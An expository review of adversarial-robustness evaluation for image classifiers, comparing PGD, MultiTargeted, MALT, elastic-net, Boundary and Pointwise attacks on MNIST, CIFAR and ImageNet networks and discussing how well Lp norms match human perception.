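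The theorem applies to a deep network only if the network's logits are linear throughout the allowed set around the image. The guarantee also fails if the attack targets only the few highest-scoring classes, because the only class for which the attack would succeed may not be among them.

To see how often ordinary PGD fails on linear classifiers, Gowal and colleagues drew a million random ones with one input and three classes. They took weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, set the input to 0 and epsilon to 1, and considered the cases where an adversarial example existed. PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time, compared with 100% for MultiTargeted. PGD always succeeded when allowed perturbations could produce either wrong class, but it succeeded 92.39% of the time when they could produce only one.

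With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer of the wrong classes could be reached within the allowed perturbation. A good classifier confuses an image with few other classes, so this weakness inflates the measured robustness of good classifiers most.

### Results at equal compute

Gowal and colleagues then compared the attacks on three adversarially trained networks: the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenge networks of Mądry and colleagues, and a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training designed to balance robustness against clean accuracy. Every run took 1,000 steps. PGD and MultiTargeted each had 1,800 restarts per image on MNIST and 180 on CIFAR-10. MultiTargeted divided its restarts among the nine wrong classes. A mixed attack added the ordinary margin loss as a tenth objective and used about 11% more compute. The figures are accuracy under attack.

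| Network and epsilon | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Mixed attack | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST challenge, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% |
| CIFAR-10 challenge, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10 with TRADES, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

The mixed attack produced the 88.36% on MNIST that the paper's abstract credits to MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted alone left the network with 88.43% accuracy, one more correctly classified image than the interval attack on the public leaderboard. Ordinary PGD beat both the mixed attack and MultiTargeted alone. On the CIFAR-10 challenge network, MultiTargeted fooled 46 more images out of 10,000 than PGD did. The comparison was demanding for MultiTargeted because Gowal and colleagues searched for the best PGD settings on each network but gave MultiTargeted one fixed set.

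On four CIFAR-10 networks, the accuracy measured under PGD levelled off as the number of restarts grew. MultiTargeted with one restart per class was a stronger attack than PGD with hundreds. On three of the four networks, targeting only the two highest-scoring wrong classes was already clearly more effective than PGD.

The gap can be much wider. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that its strongest CIFAR-10 network kept 61.10% accuracy under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. Both attacks used 200 steps, but untargeted PGD had 20 restarts in total while MultiTargeted had 20 for each class, so MultiTargeted used far more compute. Compute alone probably does not explain the gap, because untargeted PGD was slightly weaker with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps than with 20 restarts of 200 steps.

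### Why the order reverses on MNIST

The theorem suggests that MultiTargeted should do best on networks that are nearly linear around each image. Gowal and colleagues tested this by computing the gradient of every logit at 100 random points around each of ten test images. A linear network has the same gradients at every point, so the more the gradients vary in direction, the less linear the network. The CIFAR-10 networks were close to linear by this measure, but the MNIST challenge network was not.

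On a non-linear network, even a single logit difference can have many local maxima below the global one. With ten classes, MultiTargeted gives each target class only a ninth of the restarts, whereas an attack using the margin loss can use every restart on the class whose logit is closest to exceeding the true class's.

Results on three MNIST networks fit this explanation. At equal compute, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy less than PGD did on the two larger networks, to 88.89% versus 88.49% on the challenge network and 92.96% versus 91.98% on a similar network that Gowal and colleagues had trained. On a much smaller and more nearly linear network, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy more, to 73.56% versus 74.13% for PGD. With nine times as many restarts, MultiTargeted roughly matched PGD on both of the larger networks.

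The large MNIST epsilon may be part of the reason. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format, and compared the gradients at successive PGD steps. At the first step their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, averaged 0.758 for a network trained at an epsilon of 0.1 and 0.198 at 0.2. The result comes from only one small architecture, but it suggests that training against larger perturbations makes a network less linear.

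### Two ImageNet networks that changed places

The choice of attack can also change which of two defences looks better. Gowal and colleagues tested three adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 1,000 images at an epsilon of 16/255. The first was a standard 152-layer network with 64.1% clean accuracy. The second added "denoise" blocks, extra layers meant to clean up the network's features, and had 66.8% clean accuracy. The third was their own network, with 51.4%.

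The denoise network looked more robust than the standard one under tuned PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted was stronger than tuned PGD on all three networks when it targeted two or more classes.

The designers of the denoise blocks had measured robustness against randomly chosen target classes, and by that measure their network was better. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the blocks reduced the number of wrong classes an attacker could reach. A random target would then be harder to hit, and PGD would be more likely to move towards a class it cannot reach. But an attacker who accepts any wrong class needs only one reachable class, so the blocks added little or no untargeted robustness.

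### Ranking the classes by estimated distance

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a full attack on all 999 wrong ones would be very slow. The usual short cut is to attack the classes with the highest logits, but a class can have a high logit and still be hard to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by an estimate of how far away they are. If the network currently answers $\ell$, the estimate for class $j$ is

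$$d_j = \frac{z_\ell - z_j}{\|\nabla z_\ell - \nabla z_j\|}.$$

The estimated distance to a class is the gap between its logit and the highest logit, divided by the fastest rate at which a small change to the image can close that gap. Suppose class A has a gap of 2 that closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, while class B has a gap of 3 that closes at 10 per unit. Class A has the higher logit, but its estimated distance is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for B, so B is the better target.

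Melamed and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier, the class with the smallest $d_j$ has the shortest L2 perturbation. But they tested their method under L-infinity limits, where the exact distance has a different denominator, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

MALT scores the 100 classes with the highest logits, then attacks the nine with the smallest estimated distance using APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. For two ImageNet images on which attacks using the older ranking by logit had failed, the target classes that worked had the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

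MALT was compared with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, of which the targeted ones aim at the classes with the nine highest logits. AutoAttack needs up to 9,727 forward and backward passes through the network for each image, while MALT needs up to 1,900, including 100 to rank the target classes. In practice, MALT ran about five times as fast on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

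MALT was only slightly stronger than AutoAttack. It fooled the networks on every image where AutoAttack had succeeded, and lowered accuracy by a further 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points on five ImageNet networks, or one to three images out of 5,000. On four CIFAR-100 networks, the drop was between zero and 0.07 points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, lists MALT's figures as the best known for two CIFAR-100 networks, at 42.66% and 38.77%, against 42.67% and 38.83% for AutoAttack. On these networks, nearly every image with a vulnerable class had one among the nine classes with the highest logits.

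Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 left one network's accuracy unchanged at 59.84%, so scoring only 100 seems to lose nothing. Replacing APGD with another targeted attack raised the accuracy to 60.64%, a larger change than the ranking made on any network. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, so MALT attacks all of them and the ranking affects only the order.

Picking a target class at random works much worse than picking the most probable wrong class. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) studied black-box attacks, which use the network's scores but not its gradients. One such attack, SimBA, repeatedly makes a small change to the image and keeps it if the true class becomes less probable. It fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on 43% of images. Its success rate was 70% when it switched, after a few steps, to raising the probability of the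 most probable wrong class, but only 14% with a random target.

An attack that already used the margin loss gained nothing from the switch, because that loss always uses the highest-scoring wrong class. Tariolle and Yger also found no significant benefit on adversarially trained networks. But they tested only 50 images on each network, so they could not have detected a gain as small as MultiTargeted's on CIFAR-10.

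### Loss, step size and restarts

Gowal and colleagues prefer an Adam-based version of PGD, for which they suggest the margin loss and a step size of 0.1, divided by 10 halfway through the run and again after three quarters. They advise tuning these settings with a single restart, then spending the remaining compute on more restarts. No setting suits every network, and plain sign steps sometimes did better, for example on networks whose activations level off at large values.

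Tuning an existing attack can lower measured accuracy as much as switching to a new one. On the TRADES network, the public leaderboard listed 56.53% accuracy after 1,000 sign-gradient steps. Tuned PGD lowered this to 54.05% with the same total number of steps, split into 20 restarts of 50 steps each. MultiTargeted later lowered it by about one more percentage point, but used far more compute.

Sign steps of a fixed size move every pixel by the same amount each time, however small the gradient, so the search can jump back and forth across a peak. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) traces this to a step size that depends on the current gradient, which can prevent convergence even on convex problems.

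Doldo, Everett and colleagues found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) that on robust images the search often returns to a point it has already visited. Because each step depends only on the current point, the search then repeats the same loop and cannot succeed. Stopping the search when it revisits a point gave exactly the same accuracy on all 12 networks tested and reduced the number of steps by up to 96%, although the reduction was less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks.

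The attack can use the saved steps for restarts, but in tests on seven CIFAR networks, restarting after each loop lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points. The choice of loss and target had a much larger effect on the top-ranked CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, which several groups attacked at an epsilon of 8/255. Two of the figures come from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

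| Attack | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 48.19% | Xie and colleagues |
| PGD with cross-entropy, 1,000 steps | 48.19% | Doldo and colleagues |
| PGD with cross-entropy, 500 steps, restarting after each loop | 47.85% | Doldo and colleagues |
| PGD with the margin loss, 100 steps | 43.90% | Xie and colleagues |
| MALT | 42.66% | Melamed and colleagues |

Running the attack for ten times as many steps did not change the measured accuracy, but changing the loss lowered it by more than four percentage points. Gowal and colleagues found in 2019 that cross-entropy and the margin loss did about equally well on most networks, but this no longer holds for many of the strongest networks. On eight of the ten CIFAR-10 networks that Xie and colleagues tested, accuracy was more than a percentage point higher under cross-entropy than under the margin loss.

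Xie and colleagues propose a third loss, the highest probability given to any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. Attacks using it lowered accuracy more than attacks using the other losses on all 29 networks they tested, by an average of 1.22 points on ImageNet. But like the probability-based losses that Carlini and Wagner rejected, it would have a vanishing gradient on very confident networks, such as those trained by defensive distillation.

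Even with this loss, trying several targets found more failures. Xie and colleagues built a full attack around the loss and combined it with each of 16 other attacks. Of these, a targeted attack that cycled through nine classes lowered accuracy the most on every one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points.

The number of steps matters more on some networks without adversarial training. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks with a small L2 epsilon of 0.25. Among the images each network classified correctly, they counted how often the true class still scored higher than the class originally ranked second. For one network, this share fell from 60.1% after 10 steps of PGD to 8.4% after 200, while for another it fell by only 2.0 percentage points.

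A network's score after 10 steps had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with how much that score had fallen by step 200. A better predictor was how much further 10 steps lowered the true class's lead than one step did, relative to the drop a linear model would predict. This measure had a correlation of 0.811 with the later fall in score, so a short attack can at least be used to identify which networks need a longer one.

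## L1-based attacks on the MNIST challenge model

The MNIST challenge let attackers change every pixel of a digit by up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and looked for perturbations small in L1, the total size of the pixel changes. Their strongest targeted attack made the challenge network output a randomly chosen wrong digit 98.5% of the time. They also concluded that such perturbations barely alter how a digit looks, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

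### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had introduced the attack earlier that year. It adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and minimises

$$c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the Carlini–Wagner loss on the logits, $c$ sets the weight given to reaching the target, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the weight of the L1 penalty. With $\beta=0$, the objective is the same as Carlini and Wagner's. Statisticians call a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties an elastic net.

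The squared L2 penalty increases very little when a pixel that has barely changed is changed slightly more, so an attack can spread a small perturbation over many pixels with little penalty. The L1 penalty increases at the same rate from the start, so the attack leaves a pixel unchanged if changing it would do little to fool the classifier.

Suppose the target's logit is 2 behind the leader's. Changing pixel A closes the gap at a rate of 4 per unit, and changing pixel B closes it at a rate of 2 per unit. The smallest perturbation that closes the gap depends on the norm:

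| Norm minimised | Change to A | Change to B | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| L-infinity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

With the elastic-net penalty, the best changes are $0.4+0.1\beta$ for A and $0.2-0.2\beta$ for B. As $\beta$ rises, the attack changes A more and B less, and at $\beta=1$ it does not change B.

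On a real network, the attack takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then shrinks the perturbation by resetting any pixel within beta of its original value and moving every other pixel back toward its original value by beta. For example, if beta is 0.01 and a pixel's original value is 0.20, the attack resets the pixel to 0.20 if the gradient step has moved it to 0.207, and moves it back to 0.24 if the step has moved it to 0.25.

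Standard iterative shrinkage-thresholding shrinks the change to each pixel by beta times the step size, but the elastic-net attack shrinks it by beta itself. The attack's step size starts at 0.01 and then falls, so the L1 penalty is effectively at least 100 times as strong as in the stated objective. This is probably why such a small beta has a clear effect. On an ordinary MNIST network with random targets, raising beta from 0 to 0.01 cut the mean L1 size of the perturbation from 22.6 to 13.6, while the mean L2 size rose from 1.95 to 2.40 and the mean L-infinity size from 0.51 to 0.85.

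### Transfer from three undefended networks

Sharma and Chen took 1,000 random digits from the MNIST test set and, for the targeted attacks, chose a random wrong class as the target for each. They computed the adversarial examples on three undefended networks with the same architecture as the challenge network, then tried them on the challenge network. They expected an example that fooled several networks at once to be more likely to fool another. The method also needs no gradients from the challenge network, whose threshold filters can make gradients unreliable for attacks that go beyond the 0.3 limit.

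They tried three values of beta and four of the confidence margin $\kappa$, which sets how far the target class's score must exceed every other class's. For PGD, they raised epsilon from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and reported the lowest value that gave the highest success rate. The elastic-net and Carlini–Wagner results below use a $\kappa$ of 50, and the perturbation sizes are means over successful examples.

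| Attack | Goal | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | Random target | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Random target | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| PGD | Random target | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 0.60 |
| Elastic-net | Any wrong class | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Any wrong class | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| PGD | Any wrong class | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

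With random targets, the elastic-net attack had the highest success rate and the smallest perturbations in L1 and L2. In untargeted attacks, PGD succeeded slightly more often, but its perturbations were almost five times as large in L1.

The L1 penalty mattered most when the margin was small. At a $\kappa$ of 10, the untargeted success rate rose from 5.7% with a beta of 0.0001 to 39.9% with a beta of 0.01. At a $\kappa$ of 50, it rose only from 98.9% to 99.6%. The largest beta Sharma and Chen tried did best in both cases, so a larger one might have done better. Computing the targeted examples on three networks instead of one raised their success rate at a $\kappa$ of 50 from 67.2% to 98.5%.

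Mądry and colleagues claim robustness only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nearly every successful example in the table exceeds that limit, so these results do not refute their claim.

### How visible the changes are

Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion of their examples as minimal. They judged this by eye and did not test it on other people.

The published untargeted images use a $\kappa$ of 10, the setting that succeeded on only 39.9% of digits. The mean L1 size of the perturbations was 19 at this setting, compared with 58 at the setting that succeeded on 99.6%. The images appear beside PGD examples with an epsilon of 0.8, chosen so that both attacks had the same mean L-infinity size. The comparison favours the elastic-net attack, since PGD can change every pixel by up to epsilon and succeeded more than twice as often.

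The stronger settings make large changes. The average MNIST pixel has a value of about 0.13, so the pixel values in a typical image sum to about 102, and a perturbation of that L1 size could erase the digit completely. The targeted elastic-net perturbations averaged 93 in L1 size. No pixel can change by more than 1, so these perturbations altered at least 93 of the 784 pixels on average.

Many of those pixels changed by a large amount. The number of pixels that change by more than 0.5 is always at least

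$$2\|\delta\|_2^2-\|\delta\|_1 ,$$

because a pixel that changes by 0.5 or less adds nothing positive to this expression, and any other pixel adds at most 1. With the reported means, the bound is $2\times7.71^2-93.5\approx 25$ pixels.

The untargeted attack at a $\kappa$ of 30 is better evidence that small perturbations can fool the model. It succeeded on 94.5% of digits with a mean L1 perturbation of 34, though that is still a third of the white in a typical digit.

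Sharma and Chen make a stronger argument against the L-infinity limit. They point out that PGD noise is plainly visible even at an epsilon of 0.3. The challenge therefore allowed visible changes but excluded any change larger than 0.3, even to a single pixel.

### Retraining with a larger epsilon

One response to these attacks is to train the network against larger perturbations. Sharma and Chen repeated the adversarial training at ten values of epsilon and tested each network with the same PGD attack they had used to train it.

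| Training epsilon | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.38% | 95.53% |
| 0.2 | 99.00% | 92.65% |
| 0.3 | 98.16% | 91.14% |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 0.7 | 10.28% | 10.28% |

The repeated accuracy figures match the proportions of ones and sevens in the MNIST test set, which contains 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens out of 10,000 digits. Six of the networks had evidently learned to classify every image as a 1, and the network trained at 0.7 to classify every image as a 7. An attack cannot change a constant output, so accuracy was the same with and without it.

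Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 is the largest epsilon at which adversarial training works for this network. At 0.4, their result shows only that their training run failed, and other researchers have since trained MNIST networks successfully at that level. At 0.5 and above, no training method could have worked.

### Why no classifier can withstand an epsilon of 0.5

An attacker with an L-infinity epsilon of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey square, which forces the classifier to give them all the same answer. The best single answer on the MNIST test set is "1", so robust accuracy can be at most 11.35%.

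More generally, an attacker can make two images identical whenever

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty \le 2\epsilon ,$$

by moving both to the point halfway between them. If the images have different labels, no classifier can be robust on both. At an epsilon of 0.5, the condition holds for every pair of images. At 0.4, a black pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white one can fall only to 0.6, so a classifier can still tell them apart. Most pairs of different MNIST digits have some pixels that are black in one image and white in the other, which is why robustness at 0.4 is possible.

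Sharma and Chen's comparison ran PGD with epsilons of 0.6 and 0.8, which are large enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. That replacement would fool any classifier on at least 88.65% of the test set, so even the 99.9% untargeted success rate at 0.8 is weak evidence about the challenge network. The elastic-net examples also change individual pixels by up to 1, but their total L1 change is too small to produce the grey square, which would require nearly 392.

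### L1 tests with a fixed limit

Sharma and Chen reported mean perturbation sizes and did not set an L1 epsilon, so their results do not give a robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh tested MNIST networks at an L1 epsilon of 10, about a tenth of the total pixel brightness of a typical digit. They trained their own networks with the architectures used by Mądry and colleagues, and measured accuracy on 1,000 test images.

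| Training | MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | MNIST, L1 10 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4/255 | CIFAR-10, L1 2000/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 91.1% | 12.1% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Against L1 attacks | 0.0% | 78.5% | 53.4% | 66.2% |
| Against several kinds, using the worst for each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

On MNIST, L-infinity training gave no protection against L1 attacks. This result is stronger evidence of the weakness than Sharma and Chen's because the perturbations are much smaller and the limit on their size is the same for every image.

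Ordinary PGD is a poor L1 attack because the steepest step under an L1 limit changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. Tramèr and Boneh designed an attack called SLIDE that instead changes a chosen share of the pixels at each step, those with the largest gradients. It did about as well as the elastic-net attack and took less computation.

Gradient attacks made the L-infinity network look robust to L1 perturbations when it was not. The network's threshold filters masked its gradients, a problem Mądry and colleagues had already suspected in their L2 tests. Tramèr and Boneh exposed the masking with an attack that uses only the network's predicted label. The MNIST network trained against several kinds of attack also masked its gradients.

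They also proved that the two kinds of robustness can conflict. In their simplified task, each example has one strong feature, usually equal to its label of +1 or −1, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. A small L-infinity change can reverse all the weak correlations at once but barely affects the strong feature. An L1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature but has little effect on the sum of the weak ones. No classifier in this task can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, the same error as always giving the same answer. Real images need not behave this way, and on CIFAR-10 the network trained against both attacks was only about four to five percentage points less accurate against each attack than the network trained against that attack alone.

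### Do norms match what people see?

A small L1 change can alter what people see. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, edited 75 MNIST digits by hand to mislead both people and the network of Mądry and colleagues. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35, so their mean L1 size was at most about 35. People gave the original label 3% of the time, compared with 95% for unaltered digits. When an automated attack changed a similar number of pixels, people gave the original label 97% of the time. The number of changed pixels is therefore a poor guide to whether the digit is still the same. The untargeted elastic-net attack at a $\kappa$ of 30 made changes with a mean L1 size of 34, which is not small enough to guarantee that its digits kept their true labels.

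Sharif and colleagues found the same problem with L-infinity on CIFAR-10. With changes limited to 0.1, people correctly labelled 79% of images when the attack was designed to preserve their structure and 36% when it was designed to disrupt it. That limit is about three times the usual 8/255, so the result does not show that people would make such mistakes under the standard test. Conversely, slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image can change some of its pixel values by 0.87 or more without changing what it shows.

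Unlike these experiments, which tested whether people changed their answer, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested when people first noticed a change. Participants increased a perturbation step by step on a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat until they could just see a difference. The analysis covered the 42 people who passed the attention checks. If a norm matched perception, people should have stopped at about the same perturbation size, measured by that norm, whatever the pattern.

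L1 and L-infinity distances did not reliably predict when people would notice a change to an image, and L1 was especially poor. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the median L1 distance at which people noticed a change to a panda image was 8,928 for scattered coloured dots and 1,068,581 for noise from the fast gradient sign method, about 120 times as large. The L-infinity threshold varied less, but on a cat image people noticed a large square at a change of 12 per value and a small rectangle at 35.

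Every norm of this kind also ignores where in the image the changes are. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, at random places or around the eyes. If each value changes by the same amount, all the norms give the two patterns the same size, but people noticed the change around the eyes at 37 and the scattered one at 62. Among the measures tested, the L3 norm, which sums the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root, fitted people's responses best, though still poorly.

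Measures learned from data may do better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between how visible people found several kinds of attack and a distance computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier. Sen and colleagues had no success with a distance based on the last hidden layer of another network, so the result depends on how the distance is built. An attacker may also be able to fool the network used to compute the distance.

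### Should a norm limit bind the attacker?

Even a perfect measure of visibility would not show whether real attackers need to be subtle. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this is seldom necessary. They sorted attackers by what an altered input has to preserve and looked for a realistic case of each type.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
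|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given image | No convincing case found |
| The content of a given image or video | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright detector |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| A message or a working function | Spam images and malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Small norm-bounded perturbations come closest to the case in the first row. The usual example in research papers is a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could simply knock the sign over.

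Some attacks on the challenge network followed a looser rule, which required only that the digit stay recognisable. One changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright part of the digit, and reduced accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and usually succeeded within about six tries. Galloway and colleagues used an even simpler attack, adding the same amount to every pixel, which mostly alters the shade of the background. When that amount exceeded the 0.3 limit, the challenge network performed worse than an undefended one.

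These failures do not mean that a larger epsilon would have been a better rule. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that their background changes are very large in every norm, and that any limit large enough to allow them would also allow images of other digits. They also cite Sharma and Chen as showing that the network is not robust to small perturbations in other norms. That conclusion is right, but Tramèr and Boneh's later test at an L1 size of 10 is better evidence for it, because Sharma and Chen's perturbations were much larger.

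Defenders of norm limits, such as Carlini and colleagues, accept that real attackers have more freedom, but value a precise limit as a testable minimum requirement. Goodfellow, who helped introduce the L-infinity test and also co-wrote Gilmer and colleagues' paper, regards work on small perturbations as useful basic research. He and his co-authors originally meant the test as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues answer that the best solutions train directly for the test and do not seem to carry over. Evaluation also proved difficult, as the many broken defences show.

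The two sides also disagree about how much accuracy on ordinary images a defence may sacrifice. Gilmer and most of his co-authors argue that a defence that makes more mistakes on ordinary images should count as less secure, because an attacker can submit such images until the model misclassifies one. In a separate passage, Goodfellow proposes weighing errors on ordinary images against errors under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear.

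Adversarial training lowered the challenge network's clean accuracy by 0.4 points but raised its accuracy under attack at an epsilon of 0.3 from 6.4% or less to about 88%. The defence therefore reduces total errors if at least about one image in 200 comes from an attacker who keeps to the 0.3 limit. If the attackers use L1 perturbations of size 10 instead, Tramèr and Boneh's figures suggest that the defence does not reduce total errors, whatever share of the images is attacked.

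## The MNIST challenge model measured under other norms

Mądry and colleagues trained the MNIST challenge model to resist L-infinity perturbations. The L1 examples transferred to it had already suggested that it was weaker under other norms. Schott and colleagues measured it in three norms alongside five other classifiers. The model was far more robust than a plain network in L-infinity, slightly more robust in L2 and less robust in L0.

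### One smallest perturbation per image

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each image, kept the smallest perturbation that succeeded, and took the median size across images. They assigned a distance of 0 to images the classifier already misclassified and an infinite distance to images on which every attack failed. They also reported accuracy at a fixed limit in each norm: 0.3 in L-infinity, 1.5 in L2 and 12 pixels in L0.

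Some attacks used the true gradient, and others estimated it by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the scores changed. Transfer attacks used a substitute network. Decision-based attacks used only the classifier's final label, so masked gradients could not affect them. The Boundary Attack and the Pointwise Attack, both decision-based, mattered most. The attack library *Foolbox* (2017) provides reference versions of both.

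### The Boundary Attack

PGD starts at or near the original image and searches for a wrong label. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original:

1. Draw images of random noise until the classifier gives one a wrong label. A targeted attack starts instead from a real image of the target class.
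2. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same L2 distance from the original. If the label becomes right, undo the step and try another.
3. After a successful sideways step, take a small step straight towards the original, and keep it only if the label is still wrong.
4. Adjust both step sizes. If the boundary between the labels is nearly flat at this scale, about half of the sideways steps should succeed. A much lower share means that the steps are too long.
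5. Repeat until the step towards the original has shrunk almost to zero.

The two-pixel classifier from the PGD example shows why the sideways steps are needed. Its score is $3x_1-2x_2-0.5$, with class A for positive scores, and the original image $(0.6, 0.5)$ belongs to class A. Suppose the attack starts at $(0.6, 0.9)$, which the classifier puts in class B. If it moves straight towards the original, it reaches the class boundary at $(0.6, 0.65)$, a distance of 0.15 from the original. A sideways move at the same distance, to about $(0.50, 0.61)$, gives a score of −0.22. This point is still in class B, so the attack can move towards the original again and get to within about 0.086 of it, close to the true minimum of 0.083.

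The attack is slow because each query to the classifier returns only a label. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, it used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Its perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks.

Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on defensive distillation, where they did not have to correct the gradient. Converted to L2 lengths, their median distances rose with distillation from about 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had found the same pattern.

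### The Pointwise Attack

Schott and colleagues designed the Pointwise Attack to change as few pixels as possible:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the classifier gives a wrong label.
2. Go through the changed pixels one at a time and reset each to its original value, unless that would make the label right again.
3. Repeat step 2 until no remaining pixel can be reset.

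The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack also works by elimination, but it uses gradients to choose which pixel to reset. The Pointwise Attack can miss the smallest set of changes. For example, it may end with six changed pixels that are all necessary, although a different set of four would have been enough. The set it finds depends on the starting noise, so Schott and colleagues ran it ten times for their L0 results.

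### Six classifiers in three norms

The comparison included a plain convolutional network and the same design with every pixel rounded to black or white. A nearest-neighbour classifier gave each image the label of the most similar training image. The last two were versions of Schott and colleagues' own classifier, "analysis by synthesis" (ABS). Each entry lists the median distance, then the accuracy at the fixed limit.

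| Classifier | L-infinity, limit 0.3 | L2, limit 1.5 | L0, limit 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.08; 0% | 1.1; 8% | 9 pixels; 19% |
| Rounded network | 0.34; 64% | 0.9; 3% | 11 pixels; 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.19; 22% | 1.5; 53% | 10 pixels; 34% |
| Challenge model | 0.34; 88% | 1.4; 35% | 4 pixels; 0% |
| ABS | 0.23; 8% | 2.3; 80% | 22 pixels; 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 0.44; 77% | 1.3; 39% | 36 pixels; 82% |

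Changing four of the 784 pixels was enough to fool the challenge model on half of the digits, and changing up to 12 fooled it on all of them. Adversarial training had made the network less robust than the plain one under the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels.

Rounding raised the plain network's median L-infinity distance from 0.08 to 0.34 but lowered its L2 distance. An attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 for it to be rounded to white, which adds a quarter as much to the squared L2 distance as raising it to 1.

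### Is the challenge model better than a plain network in L2?

Schott and colleagues wrote that the challenge model's adversarial perturbations are as small in L2 and L0 as those of undefended networks. Their L0 results support this, but their L2 results only partly do. The challenge model's median L2 distance was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the undefended network, and its accuracy under L2 perturbations of length 1.5 was 35%, compared with 8%.

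The advantage nearly disappears at a slightly larger limit. Tramèr and Boneh trained their own network by the same method and tested it on 1,000 digits with an L2 limit of 2. Its accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network. Judging by these attacks, the model therefore has some L2 robustness, but not much.

Even the 35% may be too high, because it rests almost entirely on one attack:

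| L2 attack | Challenge model | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 9.0; 91% | 1.2; 18% |
| PGD | 4.8; 88% | 1.1; 13% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 3.4; 88% | 1.1; 37% |
| Transfer attacks | 3.7; 94% | 1.1; 14% |
| Pointwise Attack | 1.9; 71% | 3.4; 91% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.4; 37% | 1.2; 21% |
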